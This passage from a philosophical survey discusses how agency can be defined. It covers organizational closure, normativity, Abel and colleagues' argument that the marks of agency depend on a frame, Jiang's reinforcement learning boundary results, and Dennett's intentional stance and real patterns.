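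*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is hard to define. Which side supplies the energy is not a reliable test, because a gliding bird supplies very little and still steers. A statistical measure of which side influences the other would have trouble distinguishing a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, because gravity and air resistance dominate both descents except for a split second.

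Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry through *modulation*, a change that the system makes to the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. Let $S$ be the state of the agent, $E$ the state of the environment, and $Q$ the set of conditions on their interaction:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third breaks the symmetry because the agent's state changes one of the conditions, $p$, for some interval $T$. The diver changes $p$ when her leg muscles take her from standing on rock to falling freely. She does not have to control the fall for the dive to be her action.

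*Normativity* requires the system to regulate its interactions according to a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. A planet does not satisfy this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they follow no norm of hers, so they are not actions. Norms in this sense need not involve thought. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a bacterium has a norm simply because some conditions keep it going and others destroy it.

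They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes |

The kitten's own body sets the standard by which warmth is good for it, but its mother provides the warmth. The bacterium sets its own standard and also acts to meet it. It changes how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation, which tends to carry it towards higher concentrations of food. The food then sustains the chemical reactions that rebuild the bacterium.

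An observer sees a bacterium moving through a chemical gradient in space, but the bacterium senses only a concentration that rises and falls over time. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent's organization determines what counts as its environment, because it determines which outside features can affect the agent.

### How a cell keeps itself distinct

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this kind of self-production the name *autopoiesis*. A cell's reactions make and maintain its membrane, and the membrane keeps together the ingredients the reactions need.

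The more general term is *organizational closure*. In this literature, a constraint is something that channels a process while staying relatively unchanged by it, such as an enzyme that speeds up a reaction. A system has organizational closure when its own processes produce and maintain the constraints that channel them. It still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, as a cell does when it feeds.

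Barandiaran and colleagues turn this into a rule for finding the boundary. Within a region, one looks for a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. Anything that the network depends on, but that does not depend on the network, lies outside the boundary. Sunlight, for example, is outside the boundary of the algae that need it, because the sun would shine without them.

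The rule does not mention living things. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that habits or patterns of brain activity could form such networks, so they treat life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, requires closure and an internal goal, and finds that so far only organisms show both. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, natural or synthetic. Finding the second requires working out which kinds of organization and material could generate agency.

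Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that in the simplest natural agents, self-construction and action on the environment are two aspects of one organization, which we separate only in thought. A bacterium's sensing and swimming, for example, are part of its metabolism. The tradition therefore does not start with a fixed boundary and then study what crosses it, as descriptions based on the agent–environment loop do.

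Researchers have had some success finding such boundaries in the Game of Life, an artificial world made of a grid of squares that switch on and off by one rule, the same everywhere. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, reports that Randall Beer derived the glider's boundary from its organizational closure. But patterns that lose closure for a while, or change from one kind of closure to another, require further decisions, and Biehl thinks this is probably why Beer gave no general definition. Biehl himself counts a pattern as an entity if every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles meet this condition, so being an entity in this sense is not enough for agency.

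### Why rocks and thermostats fail

A rock fails the conditions because chemical bonds hold it together without any ongoing process.

A thermostat regulates temperature, but a manufacturer made its sensor and switch, a householder chose the 20 degrees, and somebody else has to fix the switch if it breaks. The thermostat is also no worse off when the room goes cold. For the same reason, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimizes a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. This criterion would exclude many learning systems that engineers call agents.

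This argument draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1968 that people *accord* an identity to an artefact, whereas an organism owns its identity. For Jonas, an organism continues to exist only through what it does. A thermostat that has been idle all summer is still a thermostat, but a cell whose chemistry stops begins to fall apart. On this reasoning, a feedback device can correct errors but has nothing at stake in doing so.

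Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces this way of thinking about norms to Jonas and finds a problematic ambiguity in it. ("Enactive" theories explain minds through the activity of living bodies.) The step from facts about survival to norms needs defending, because one can agree that some conditions keep a cell going and others destroy it, yet deny that the cell *ought* to keep going.

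Like Jonas, the philosopher Fred Dretske denied that thermostats act, but he gave a different reason and drew the line in a different place. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he observes that the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and so carries information about it. But the bending switches on the heater because an engineer connected the two. In an animal that learns, an internal state can come to control movement because of what that state has indicated in the animal's own past. Dretske holds that the information explains the behaviour as a reason does only when this has happened. An inherited reflex fails this test, so a bacterium with an inherited way of steering would probably fail it too.

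### A law that belongs to the agent

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) focus on how an act begins. We can trace a movement back from the muscles to motor neurons, then to the motor cortex, but no stage is obviously the start. They propose *agent determinism*, the idea that an agent has its own law, at a coarser level than its neurons, and that this law initiates its actions.

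The difficulty is that a coarse description normally *supervenes* on the fine one, meaning that it cannot change unless the fine one does. Let $x_t$ be the fine-grained state and $X_t=b(x_t)$ the coarse one. Suppose that the coarse state helps to determine what happens next:

$$x_{t+1}=p(x_t,X_t)=p(x_t,b(x_t))=p'(x_t)$$

Ohmura and colleagues conclude that the coarse state is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies events without causing any of them.

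Their way round this is to add something that does not supervene on $x$. Suppose two parts of a neural network compute the functions $X$ and $Y$. A sequence of index numbers, $c$, specifies an equation between such functions, for instance $XY=YX$, which requires the same result in either order. The difference between the two sides is an error $\varepsilon$, and feedback adjusts the network to reduce it. Leaving out some further variables, the model is

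$$x_{t+1}=p\big(x_t,\ \varepsilon(c_t,x_t)\big),\qquad c_{T+1}=P(c_T).$$

The law $P$ plays the role of the "I". When $P$ changes the equation, a new error appears, and the system moves until the error is gone.

Ohmura and colleagues prefer this to the intentional stance because predicting a system's behavior is different from finding the mechanism that produces it. They add that the stance may give different results depending on how much agency the observer assumes at the outset. In their ranking, agency rises from pursuing a goal to switching goals, generating goals, and finally agent determinism.

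One can define a system with two such laws mathematically, but that does not show that brains are such systems. Ohmura and colleagues say it is unclear how an experimenter could intervene on the index sequence in a real brain. They also leave open how a system comes to have meaningful goals.

They leave a further problem unresolved. Any physical system that follows the model has to store the index sequence somewhere. If we include that storage in $x$, a single law governs everything, and $c$ becomes a function of $x$ that drops out just as $X$ did. They reply to critics of such causation that physics can be causally complete without each level being complete. But that reply works only if somebody has already sorted the variables into levels.

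Ohmura and colleagues also deliberately set aside the question of how an agent separates itself from its environment. In their model, the lower level contains the agent's body and its surroundings as one system, which several agents can share. The boundary is therefore between levels, so a person's hand is on the same side as the table it rests on.

### Four conditions and several timescales

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, start from organizational closure and ask what else an agent needs. They add time to the diagrams of relational biology, which show which of an organism's processes produce which others. An enzyme acts on one timescale, wears out on another, and must be replaced before its loss stops the process it supports. Closure therefore requires constraints that last long enough to act and processes that renew them soon enough.

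In the model each process has a characteristic time, and certain differences between these times must include at least one positive and one negative value. This rules out a one-way chain in which every process simply waits for the one before it. López-Díaz and Gershenson then distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
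|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | Order that outside constraints sustain |
| Goal-directedness | Favours changes that keep it viable | Pursuit of a goal that a designer assigned |
| Agency | Uses an internal structure, shaped by its history, to adjust its dealings with the environment in advance | Feedback with fixed sensors and targets |
| Open-endedness | Rebuilds the variables and norms that define its future options | Learning that only adjusts parameters |

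They delete parts of the diagram to see which relations matter. Without the arrows for sensing and response, the system can still maintain itself, so it is autonomous. But it can no longer adjust how it interacts with the environment, so it is not an agent. They insist that the resulting order is not an evolutionary ladder, since a system can have some of these features without others.

López-Díaz and Gershenson think it is too permissive to identify agency with adaptive self-stabilization, and they count the 2009 account of Barandiaran and colleagues among those that do. This seems a little unfair, as that account also requires the system to generate its own norms. The real difference is that López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation, so they don't count a system that only restores itself after a disturbance as an agent.

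Much of the theory is still a proposal. López-Díaz and Gershenson translate their diagrams into a network of probabilities, but they have not proved that the diagrams determine that network, and they describe it as one admissible way to realize them. They also propose six measures. The one for anticipation tests whether a system's internal variables help to predict its future viability, and then whether disrupting those variables impairs the actions that keep it viable. Both results are necessary, because the variables might predict viability without causing anything. Only one of the six, a measure of open-endedness, had already been tested in separate work. For slime moulds and for "xenobots", which researchers build from living cells, they describe what to measure but report no scores.

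### A flame, a virus and a company

A candle flame is harder to exclude than a thermostat. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax, the vapour burns, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. Each process would stop without at least one of the others, so the flame seems to satisfy the network rule that Barandiaran and colleagues use for individuality. If their account excludes the flame, it is because the flame does not regulate its interactions with the environment to keep itself alight. López-Díaz and Gershenson can exclude it sooner, because a flame does not make or repair the wick that channels its fuel.

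A virus particle does nothing to renew itself outside a cell, but inside one its genes redirect the cell's machinery to make more particles. López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that the virus is autonomous in isolation but accept that virus and host together can take part in agent-like processes. Whether we find such processes therefore depends on whether we test the particle or the infected cell.

Whether a company draws its own boundary depends on what we count as its parts. Sales pay for wages, wages keep the staff, and the staff make the sales. If the parts are activities such as selling and paying wages, each would stop without the others, and the company looks like a network that maintains itself. If the parts are people, the company isn't such a network, because they would go on living after it closed. The company's norms are also mixed, since the owners may choose its purpose, but it has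 to stay solvent whatever they choose. Barandiaran and colleagues let social habits count as processes in a network, but they leave collective agency for later work.

### Does choosing where to look create what one finds?

These cases suggest an objection to the whole approach. We can find closure only after choosing which processes to track, at what scale and over what period. Over one minute, a cell's enzymes may look as permanent as a thermostat's switch. If we widen the thermostat's boundary to include the household that repairs it, the switch's repairs also come from inside the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept part of this. They say closure is always a hypothesis relative to a target, and they require an investigator to state the phenomenon, scale, time window and candidate boundary before testing.

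Proponents of this view reply that the investigator's choice of boundary and timescale determines what she tests, but not the result. Once she has chosen, she can disable a suspected constraint and see whether the system restores it. A bacterium that loses its flagella can grow new ones, but a thermostat never repairs a broken switch. She should then repeat the test with other plausible boundaries and timescales, and trust the result less if it holds for only one of them.

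This is a good answer to the charge that observers invent closure, but it does not show that the world has only one correct boundary. A cell and the animal that contains it may both pass the tests, and Barandiaran and colleagues expect autonomous systems to nest and even to share material. The tests also require a list of candidate processes. Garrabrant worries that starting from a list of objects may mean starting from the wrong list, and the same worry applies here.

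Asymmetry is more vulnerable to the objection than closure is. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition of the interaction and what as an ordinary variable. If we can describe $p$ as one more variable with its own equation, the third equation no longer differs in kind from the other two. They answer that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are hard to redescribe this way. But they still want a more principled definition, ideally one that we could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables to find the system, its environment and its norms. Their current definition does not allow this, and Abel and colleagues argue that no such definition can avoid depending on a frame.

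## The argument that every mark of agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that anyone judging whether a system is an agent has to supply something the system does not. They start from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues and split its normativity condition into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it. This gives four marks of agency, each of which requires a commitment before anyone can judge whether a system has it.

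| Mark of agency | What somebody has to supply first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A line between inside and outside | A person with a stick |
| Source of action | A reference object, such as a set of causal variables | A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over |
| Goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones | A rock that has the "goal" of rolling downhill |
| Adaptation | A class of changes in behaviour that count as adapting | A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs |

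Once there is a boundary, agency is the combination of the other three marks, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on these commitments. They expect this to remain true however the debate over the exact definition of agency is settled.

But a judgment can need a prior commitment for different reasons. Even if we agree on what "speed" means and know every fact about a train, we still have to choose what to measure a passenger's speed against. Astronomers had to settle the unclear meaning of "planet" before they could say whether Pluto is one, but after that there was nothing left to choose. A detective may have to guess which of two brothers with identical boots left a footprint, although one of them certainly did. This is *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits more than one answer. Only the passenger's speed is frame-relative. The support that Abel and colleagues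 give for their four marks includes all three kinds of dependence.

### Two boundaries, two guarantees

Abel and colleagues rely on two reinforcement learning researchers in discussing boundaries. Co-author Anna Harutyunyan had noted in her 2020 essay *What is an agent?* that we can plausibly count the stick as part of the person or leave it out. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) showed that such a choice can change the mathematics.

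Jiang considers a program that learns to play a video game from the pixels on the screen. The full image is inconveniently large, so the program first shrinks it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. The program does the same calculations either way. But much of the theory is about a quantity called $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Since the two descriptions have different states, they generally have different versions of $Q^*$.

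His smallest example has one step and two equally likely contexts, A and B. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner predicts rewards by choosing from a fixed set of functions, but here the set contains only one, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts. The learner therefore treats A and B alike. Without changing its behaviour, we can just as well describe the problem as having one context, in which the action gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

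A standard kind of theorem gives a minimum for the expected reward $v$ that the learner will earn:

$$v\ \ge\ v^*-2\sqrt{C(\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^*$ is the best possible expected reward, which is 0.5 in both descriptions. The number $C$ reflects how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 when there is only one action. The error $\epsilon$ comes from limited data, and we can set it to 0. The term $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared gap between the true expected reward in each context and the prediction of the best function in the stock.

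If A and B are separate contexts, the prediction is off by 0.5 in each of them:

$$\epsilon_{\text{approx}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)^2+\tfrac12(0-0.5)^2=0.25,\qquad v\ \ge\ 0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$$

If there is one context with a random reward, the true expected reward is 0.5. The prediction is then exactly right, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0, and the theorem guarantees 0.5.

The same theorem therefore guarantees the same learner 0.5 under one boundary and $-0.5$ under the other. The second guarantee is worthless, because no reward in the example is below 0. As Jiang points out, the learner doesn't lose anything, since it has only one action and earns 0.5 on average under either boundary.

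### An analysis that ignores the boundary

Jiang repairs the theory by stating it without referring to individual states. Its assumptions and its definition of the best achievable reward may mention states and actions only through the values of the learner's functions, averaged over data that normally arise from running the task. These averages do not depend on the boundary, because at any given moment in the game the learner's function returns the same number whether we call its input the large image or the small one.

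The usual assumption is that the stock contains a function that gives the true expected reward in every context. Jiang asks only for a function $f^*$ that meets two weaker conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[f^*]=\mathbb{E}_\nu[r],\qquad L(f')-L(f^*)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f'-f^*)^2\big]$$

The first condition requires the predictions of $f^*$ to match the rewards on average, for every distribution $\nu$ of situations and actions that the learner's possible policies would produce. The second condition uses $L$, a function's average squared error on the training data $\mu$. It requires the error of any other function $f'$ in the stock to exceed that of $f^*$ by exactly the average squared difference between the two functions, so a learner that minimizes $L$ will find $f^*$.

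A learner may reject a function that is correct on average. Suppose A and B both yield exactly 0.5, and the learner has two functions to choose from. One predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which is correct on average, and the other predicts 0.6 in both. The first has an average squared error of 0.25 and the second 0.01, so the learner will choose the second.

When both conditions hold, the guarantee becomes

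$$v\ \ge\ v(f^*)-2\sqrt{C\epsilon},$$

where $v(f^*)$ is the expected reward from always taking the action that $f^*$ rates highest. In the original example, the constant prediction of 0.5 satisfies both conditions, so the guarantee is 0.5 under either boundary. Jiang also proves a similar result for Fitted Q-Iteration, an algorithm for tasks with many steps. He does not want researchers to give up analyses that depend on the boundary, because their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

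Another advantage of the new conditions is that one can in principle test them on data. Jiang proves that no algorithm can reliably do this for the old assumption. Suppose there are so many contexts that none appears twice in the sample, and half the rewards are 1 and half are 0. The data would look the same whether each reward was a coin flip or was fully determined by its context. Someone who could restore an earlier context and run it again would soon find out which, but an ordinary learner cannot do this.

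Some features of a learner stay the same when the boundary between agent and environment changes. One is the average reward that a given policy earns from the usual starting conditions, because we can measure it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. But the best achievable reward can change, since it depends on what information the agent has. Jiang describes an extreme boundary where the environment's initial state already contains every random number it will ever use. Nothing that happens afterwards is random, so an agent following the best policy plays like someone who knows every dice roll in advance.

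This is the same kind of relativity as the passenger's speed. Even if we know everything about the game and agree on what "best achievable reward" means, we still have to specify a boundary. But Jiang's results concern how well an agent can do, and he treats the program as the agent in all of his descriptions. He does not show that moving the boundary can make an agent stop being one.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem different from the other marks, because drawing it differently could just mean talking about a different agent. They reply that their argument also rests on the other marks. Barandiaran and colleagues could also object that a list of plausible boundaries does not count against their claim that a bacterium itself produces one of them.

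The choice is also probably not always arbitrary. In another of Jiang's examples, slightly simplified here, a learner imitates an expert. At the end of a game the player presses one of two buttons, and a signal determines which one wins. Good play earlier in the game makes the left button more likely to win. An expert who can see the signal wins every time, so she has no reason to play the earlier part well. A learner who cannot see it should play the earlier part well and then press left, which the expert's demonstrations may not teach at all. Anyone training this learner therefore has a good reason to put the signal outside the agent's view.

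### Where an action begins

Abel and colleagues introduce the second mark with the example of a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. We could describe falling as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement.

But the bird's energy also came from elsewhere. It ate seeds from plants that grew in sunlight. It is unclear how far back one should trace the energy, which is partly a problem with the word "source". Barandiaran and colleagues had already rejected energy supply as a test and replaced it with modulation.

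The main support for the second claim comes from Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that finding an agent in a causal model depends on the choice of variables. Abel and colleagues conclude from this that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not. They do not work through such a case.

Two causal models can disagree because one of them leaves something out. If a model of the demolition contains only the state of the wall from one moment to the next, nothing outside the wall can be the source of its fall. Adding the ball corrects the model, so more information resolves the disagreement, as it does in the detective's problem. Showing that the source of an action is frame-relative requires two adequate models that still disagree.

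Such pairs may well exist. In Barandiaran and colleagues' account, for example, the modeller's choice of what counts as a condition of the interaction can decide which side is active. But a few examples would not show that the source of every action depends on the choice of variables. Perhaps every adequate model of a bird taking off puts the source in the bird.

### A reward of zero

The argument about goals is supported by a mathematical result from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which researchers observe behaviour and try to work out which reward function would make it optimal. Abel and colleagues trace this classical result to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. It shows that a reward function equal to zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

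The proof takes one line. A policy $\pi$ has the value

$$v^\pi=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If every reward is 0, then $v^\pi=0$ for every policy. No policy is better than any other, so all of them are optimal.

Zero reward is a strange goal to attribute to anything, because a system with that goal would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. But it is easy to construct a less empty goal by giving the system a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else. Under this reward function, a rock rolling down a slope earns the maximum reward. Abel and colleagues mention a rock with the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat that always gives the same output and so seems to aim at that output. They argue that we need some further principle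 to say why such goals are meaningless.

Researchers have proposed several principles for narrowing down the possible reward functions. One is Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations, although the paper Abel and colleagues cite for it is titled *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Another is maximum entropy, which assumes no more about the behaviour than the observations require. Dennett proposes asking how useful it is to explain a system by its goals.

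The result about zero reward shows that behaviour alone does not determine the goal, though Abel and colleagues add the qualification "without intervention". Suppose we open a window in January. A working thermostat will run the heater for longer, while one with a stuck switch will carry on as before. That is good evidence that the broken thermostat does not have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. But it does not rule out the goal of sending the same signal forever, and no experiment on behaviour could rule out zero reward.

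We could also open the thermostat and look for a part that stores a target temperature. Someone who thinks a goal is an internal state of this kind will say that the thermostat had its goal all along and that watching its behaviour was a poor way to find it. But if having a goal is just showing a certain pattern of behaviour, there is no further fact to discover, and we can choose between descriptions that fit the pattern equally well. So the step from the mathematical result to frame-relativity requires a theory of what goals are, and Abel and colleagues do not defend one.

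Finally, they argue that we have to decide which goals count as meaningful. Barandiaran and colleagues count only norms that come from what keeps the system going. The bacterium meets this rule and neither thermostat does, and once we adopt the rule we don't need to add a frame for goals. The decision is therefore more like the one about Pluto. It would be arbitrary only if there were no reason to prefer one definition of a goal to another, and the zero reward function is irrelevant to whether such a reason exists.

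### Adaptive with respect to what?

For the fourth mark, adaptivity, Abel and colleagues draw on Lotfi Zadeh's *On the definition of adaptivity* (1963). They quote his view that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the important question is what it is adaptive to. They give the example of a reinforcement learning policy that acts differently in different states. The policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts, since it always does the same thing in the same state.

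When Zadeh was writing, engineers could not agree on what "adaptive" meant. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe a "profusion of definitions" in those years. They differed over what adapted, what it adapted to, how quickly, and from whose point of view. In 1957, for example, Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and improves it by adjusting its parameters.

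Peterson, DeVries and Melsa objected to Zadeh's proposal in *Memory Systems Study*, a University of Arizona report for 1962–63. They understood him as calling a system adaptive if it performs satisfactorily for a given set of inputs and a given set of requirements. This, they argued, makes "adaptive" mean the same as "successful", so every control system would be adaptive. They wanted a definition based entirely on what a system does, because behaviour stays the same whichever model we use to describe it. But they could not find one and had to make some assumptions about the system's structure.

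*Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023) reports that the definition still varies between research communities. Even a member of the opposing camp accepts part of what Abel and colleagues claim. The lecture notes for Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis*, which draw on a course by Di Paolo, treat adaptivity as dependent on an observer who chooses the scale and level of detail of the description.

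The problem goes beyond an ambiguous word. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article, defines an adaptive controller as one with a lower level that carries out a control policy and an upper level that selects that policy from a set. Whether a device fits this definition depends on which policies are in the set.

One of the article's examples is a relay, which always pushes equally hard towards its target. Suppose it pushes with a force of 10. When the error is 1, it acts like a controller that multiplies the error by 10. When the error is 5, it acts like one that multiplies it by 2. If the set contains only policies that multiply the error by a fixed number, the relay seems to keep selecting a new policy, so it is adaptive. If the set also contains relays, it follows one policy all the time and is not adaptive. The definition and the facts are the same in both cases, but the answer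 depends on which set we specify, so being adaptive, in this sense, really is frame-relative.

But the same article argues that judgments of adaptivity are not arbitrary. It describes adaptivity as a relation between a controller, the system it controls and the controller's purpose. Every controller is adaptive from some point of view, but once people agree on a point of view, well-defined procedures determine how adaptive a controller is. The article also presents the freedom to choose the set as an advantage, because engineers can treat existing adaptive controllers as basic policies and build further adaptive controllers on top of them.

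Some differences between controllers also show up however we label them. If an experimenter reverses the sign of the input to a simple servo, a device that corrects its own position, the servo pushes the wrong way and begins to oscillate. A person tracking a moving target notices the reversal and changes her response in less than half a second. We can call the servo adaptive if we count each fixed output voltage as a separate policy, but it will still oscillate.

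*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) accepts this relativity and defines adaptive intelligence with respect to a range of tasks and contexts. The system itself must make "a substantive fraction" of the decisions that govern its behaviour, and adapting to one task must not destroy its ability to do earlier ones. Specifying the tasks and contexts removes one source of disagreement, but people could still disagree about how much is substantive. The paper deliberately treats adaptivity as a matter of degree, on the grounds that no real system will make all of these decisions itself.

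### From the marks to agency itself

Even if all four marks depended on the frame, it would not follow that agency does. Whether a cup is to the left of a plate depends on where one sits at the table, and so does whether the plate is to the left of the cup. But the claim that each is to the left of the other is false from every seat. To show that agency depends on the frame, one needs a system that has all four marks in one acceptable frame and lacks at least one of them in another.

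Whether a thermostat counts as an agent may depend on the frame. Suppose we draw the boundary around its sensor and switch, use a model in which the switch causes the heater's changes, and count a goal as meaningful if it helps us predict the device. The thermostat then has all four marks of agency if any regular response to temperature counts as adapting, but only three if adapting requires a change in its rule. This example supports Abel and colleagues, but it doesn't establish anything about all systems. Their supporting claims concern "nearly all" agents, "many" systems, or the existence of some cases, whereas their conclusion is about any measurement of any system's agency.

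Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and say that they offer neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof, though they suspect that the necessary pieces already exist in the field. A proof would have to state which frames are allowed. If every frame is allowed, including one in which rolling downhill counts as a meaningful goal, it is easy to get different verdicts on whether almost anything is an agent. Allowing only some frames requires a standard for excluding the others. Two of the argument's four claims already refer to "plausible" boundaries or variables, which suggests that Abel and colleagues don't regard all frames as equally good.

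Three of the co-authors, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, have since taken up a related problem in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*. They ask what happens to the theory if constructing a state from raw observations is part of intelligent behaviour. In Jiang's video game, shrinking the image would then no longer be a preliminary step that we can assign to either the agent or the environment. They argue that maximizing reward is not enough in this case, and propose an additional principle of "coherence", a kind of coupling between agent and environment. Their paper is a sketch that leaves the technical development for later.

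Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reach a partly similar conclusion from anthropology and sociology. They hold that agency emerges from social interactions rather than being a property of an individual, and that it can change with the observer or the social or legal context. This claim goes further than Abel and colleagues need. Two engineers who agree on a boundary, a set of variables, a test for goals and a standard for adaptation should agree on whether a thermostat is an agent, regardless of their social context.

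## Agency as what the intentional stance usefully describes

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argues that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and with far less effort than other methods need. On his account, having goals is nothing more than being predictable in this way, so we do not have to look inside the thing for goals first. A rock rolling downhill does not qualify, because saying that it wants to reach the bottom does not help us predict where it goes.

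### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know of a system's make-up, as when we work out where a dropped stone will land. From the *design stance*, we assume that the system will work as designed. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whether it contains springs or a chip. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to capture her undefended queen.

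Dennett had introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His critic, the philosopher Stephen Stich, quotes him in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) as holding that whether an object qualifies is a pragmatic question, separate from whether it "really" has beliefs. Some computers are therefore undeniably intentional systems, whatever we think about machine consciousness.

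*True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can only guess at. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett accepts part of each view, holding that belief is objective but that we can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it works.

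He imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone, competing with an ordinary human. They overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband to buy wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can calculate the same result particle by particle, but the human's success would look like a miracle to anyone who knew only physics. According to a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, the human can succeed because patterns of belief and desire hold despite physical disturbances. If a road is closed, the husband takes another one, so the particles follow different paths but the wine still arrives.

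### Real patterns and compression

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a test for whether a pattern like this is real. His simplest example is a picture of 900 black and white dots in ten rows of ninety. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which makes five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. With nine wrong dots, for instance, the list takes about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to give each dot's position. As the noise increases, the list grows until sending it with the rule is no shorter than sending every dot.

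On this definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. Dennett takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it. Naming the picture "F" and sending that single letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because the receiver would need a name for every possible picture, and telling $2^{900}$ pictures apart takes 900 bits, as many as the dot-by-dot list.

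Dennett uses the Game of Life, the grid world in which Beer looked for the boundary of a glider, to get from dots to beliefs. If exactly three of a square's eight neighbours are on, the square will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. This rule predicts everything in that world without error. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and similar patterns, and it could play chess against itself. By one estimate, a machine of this kind that also reproduces itself would take up $10^{13}$ squares, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each square were a millimetre wide.

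To predict the machine's next chess move from the physical stance, we would have to update trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realized that the machine was playing chess could instead predict the move by working out White's best move in her head. She might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine, but she would avoid almost all the calculation.

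### The charge of instrumentalism

An instrumentalist holds that talk of beliefs and goals is only a tool for prediction and does not describe anything real. Critics have attributed this view to Dennett because he compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than pieces of matter. Dennett replies that some such points deserve to be taken more seriously than others. The centre of the smallest sphere containing all the socks he has ever lost is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but only the centre of gravity helps represent real forces.

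Dennett's stronger argument is that someone who bets on other people's behaviour from the intentional stance will do much better than chance. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. This difference would be hard to explain if people merely encouraged each other to see the patterns that the intentional stance picks out. Dennett also holds that these patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign will probably draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, and what passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does.

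This position is weaker than that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thinks beliefs are real only if the same pattern also exists as structures in the brain. Dennett thinks the order we see in behaviour could be the combined effect of many small processes. A bird's wing similarly conforms to aerodynamic principles that are not written anywhere in the bird. He also doubts Paul Churchland's view that neuroscience will replace talk of beliefs. Predictions based on a description of the neurons would contain fewer errors, but making them might take so much work that nobody would want to.

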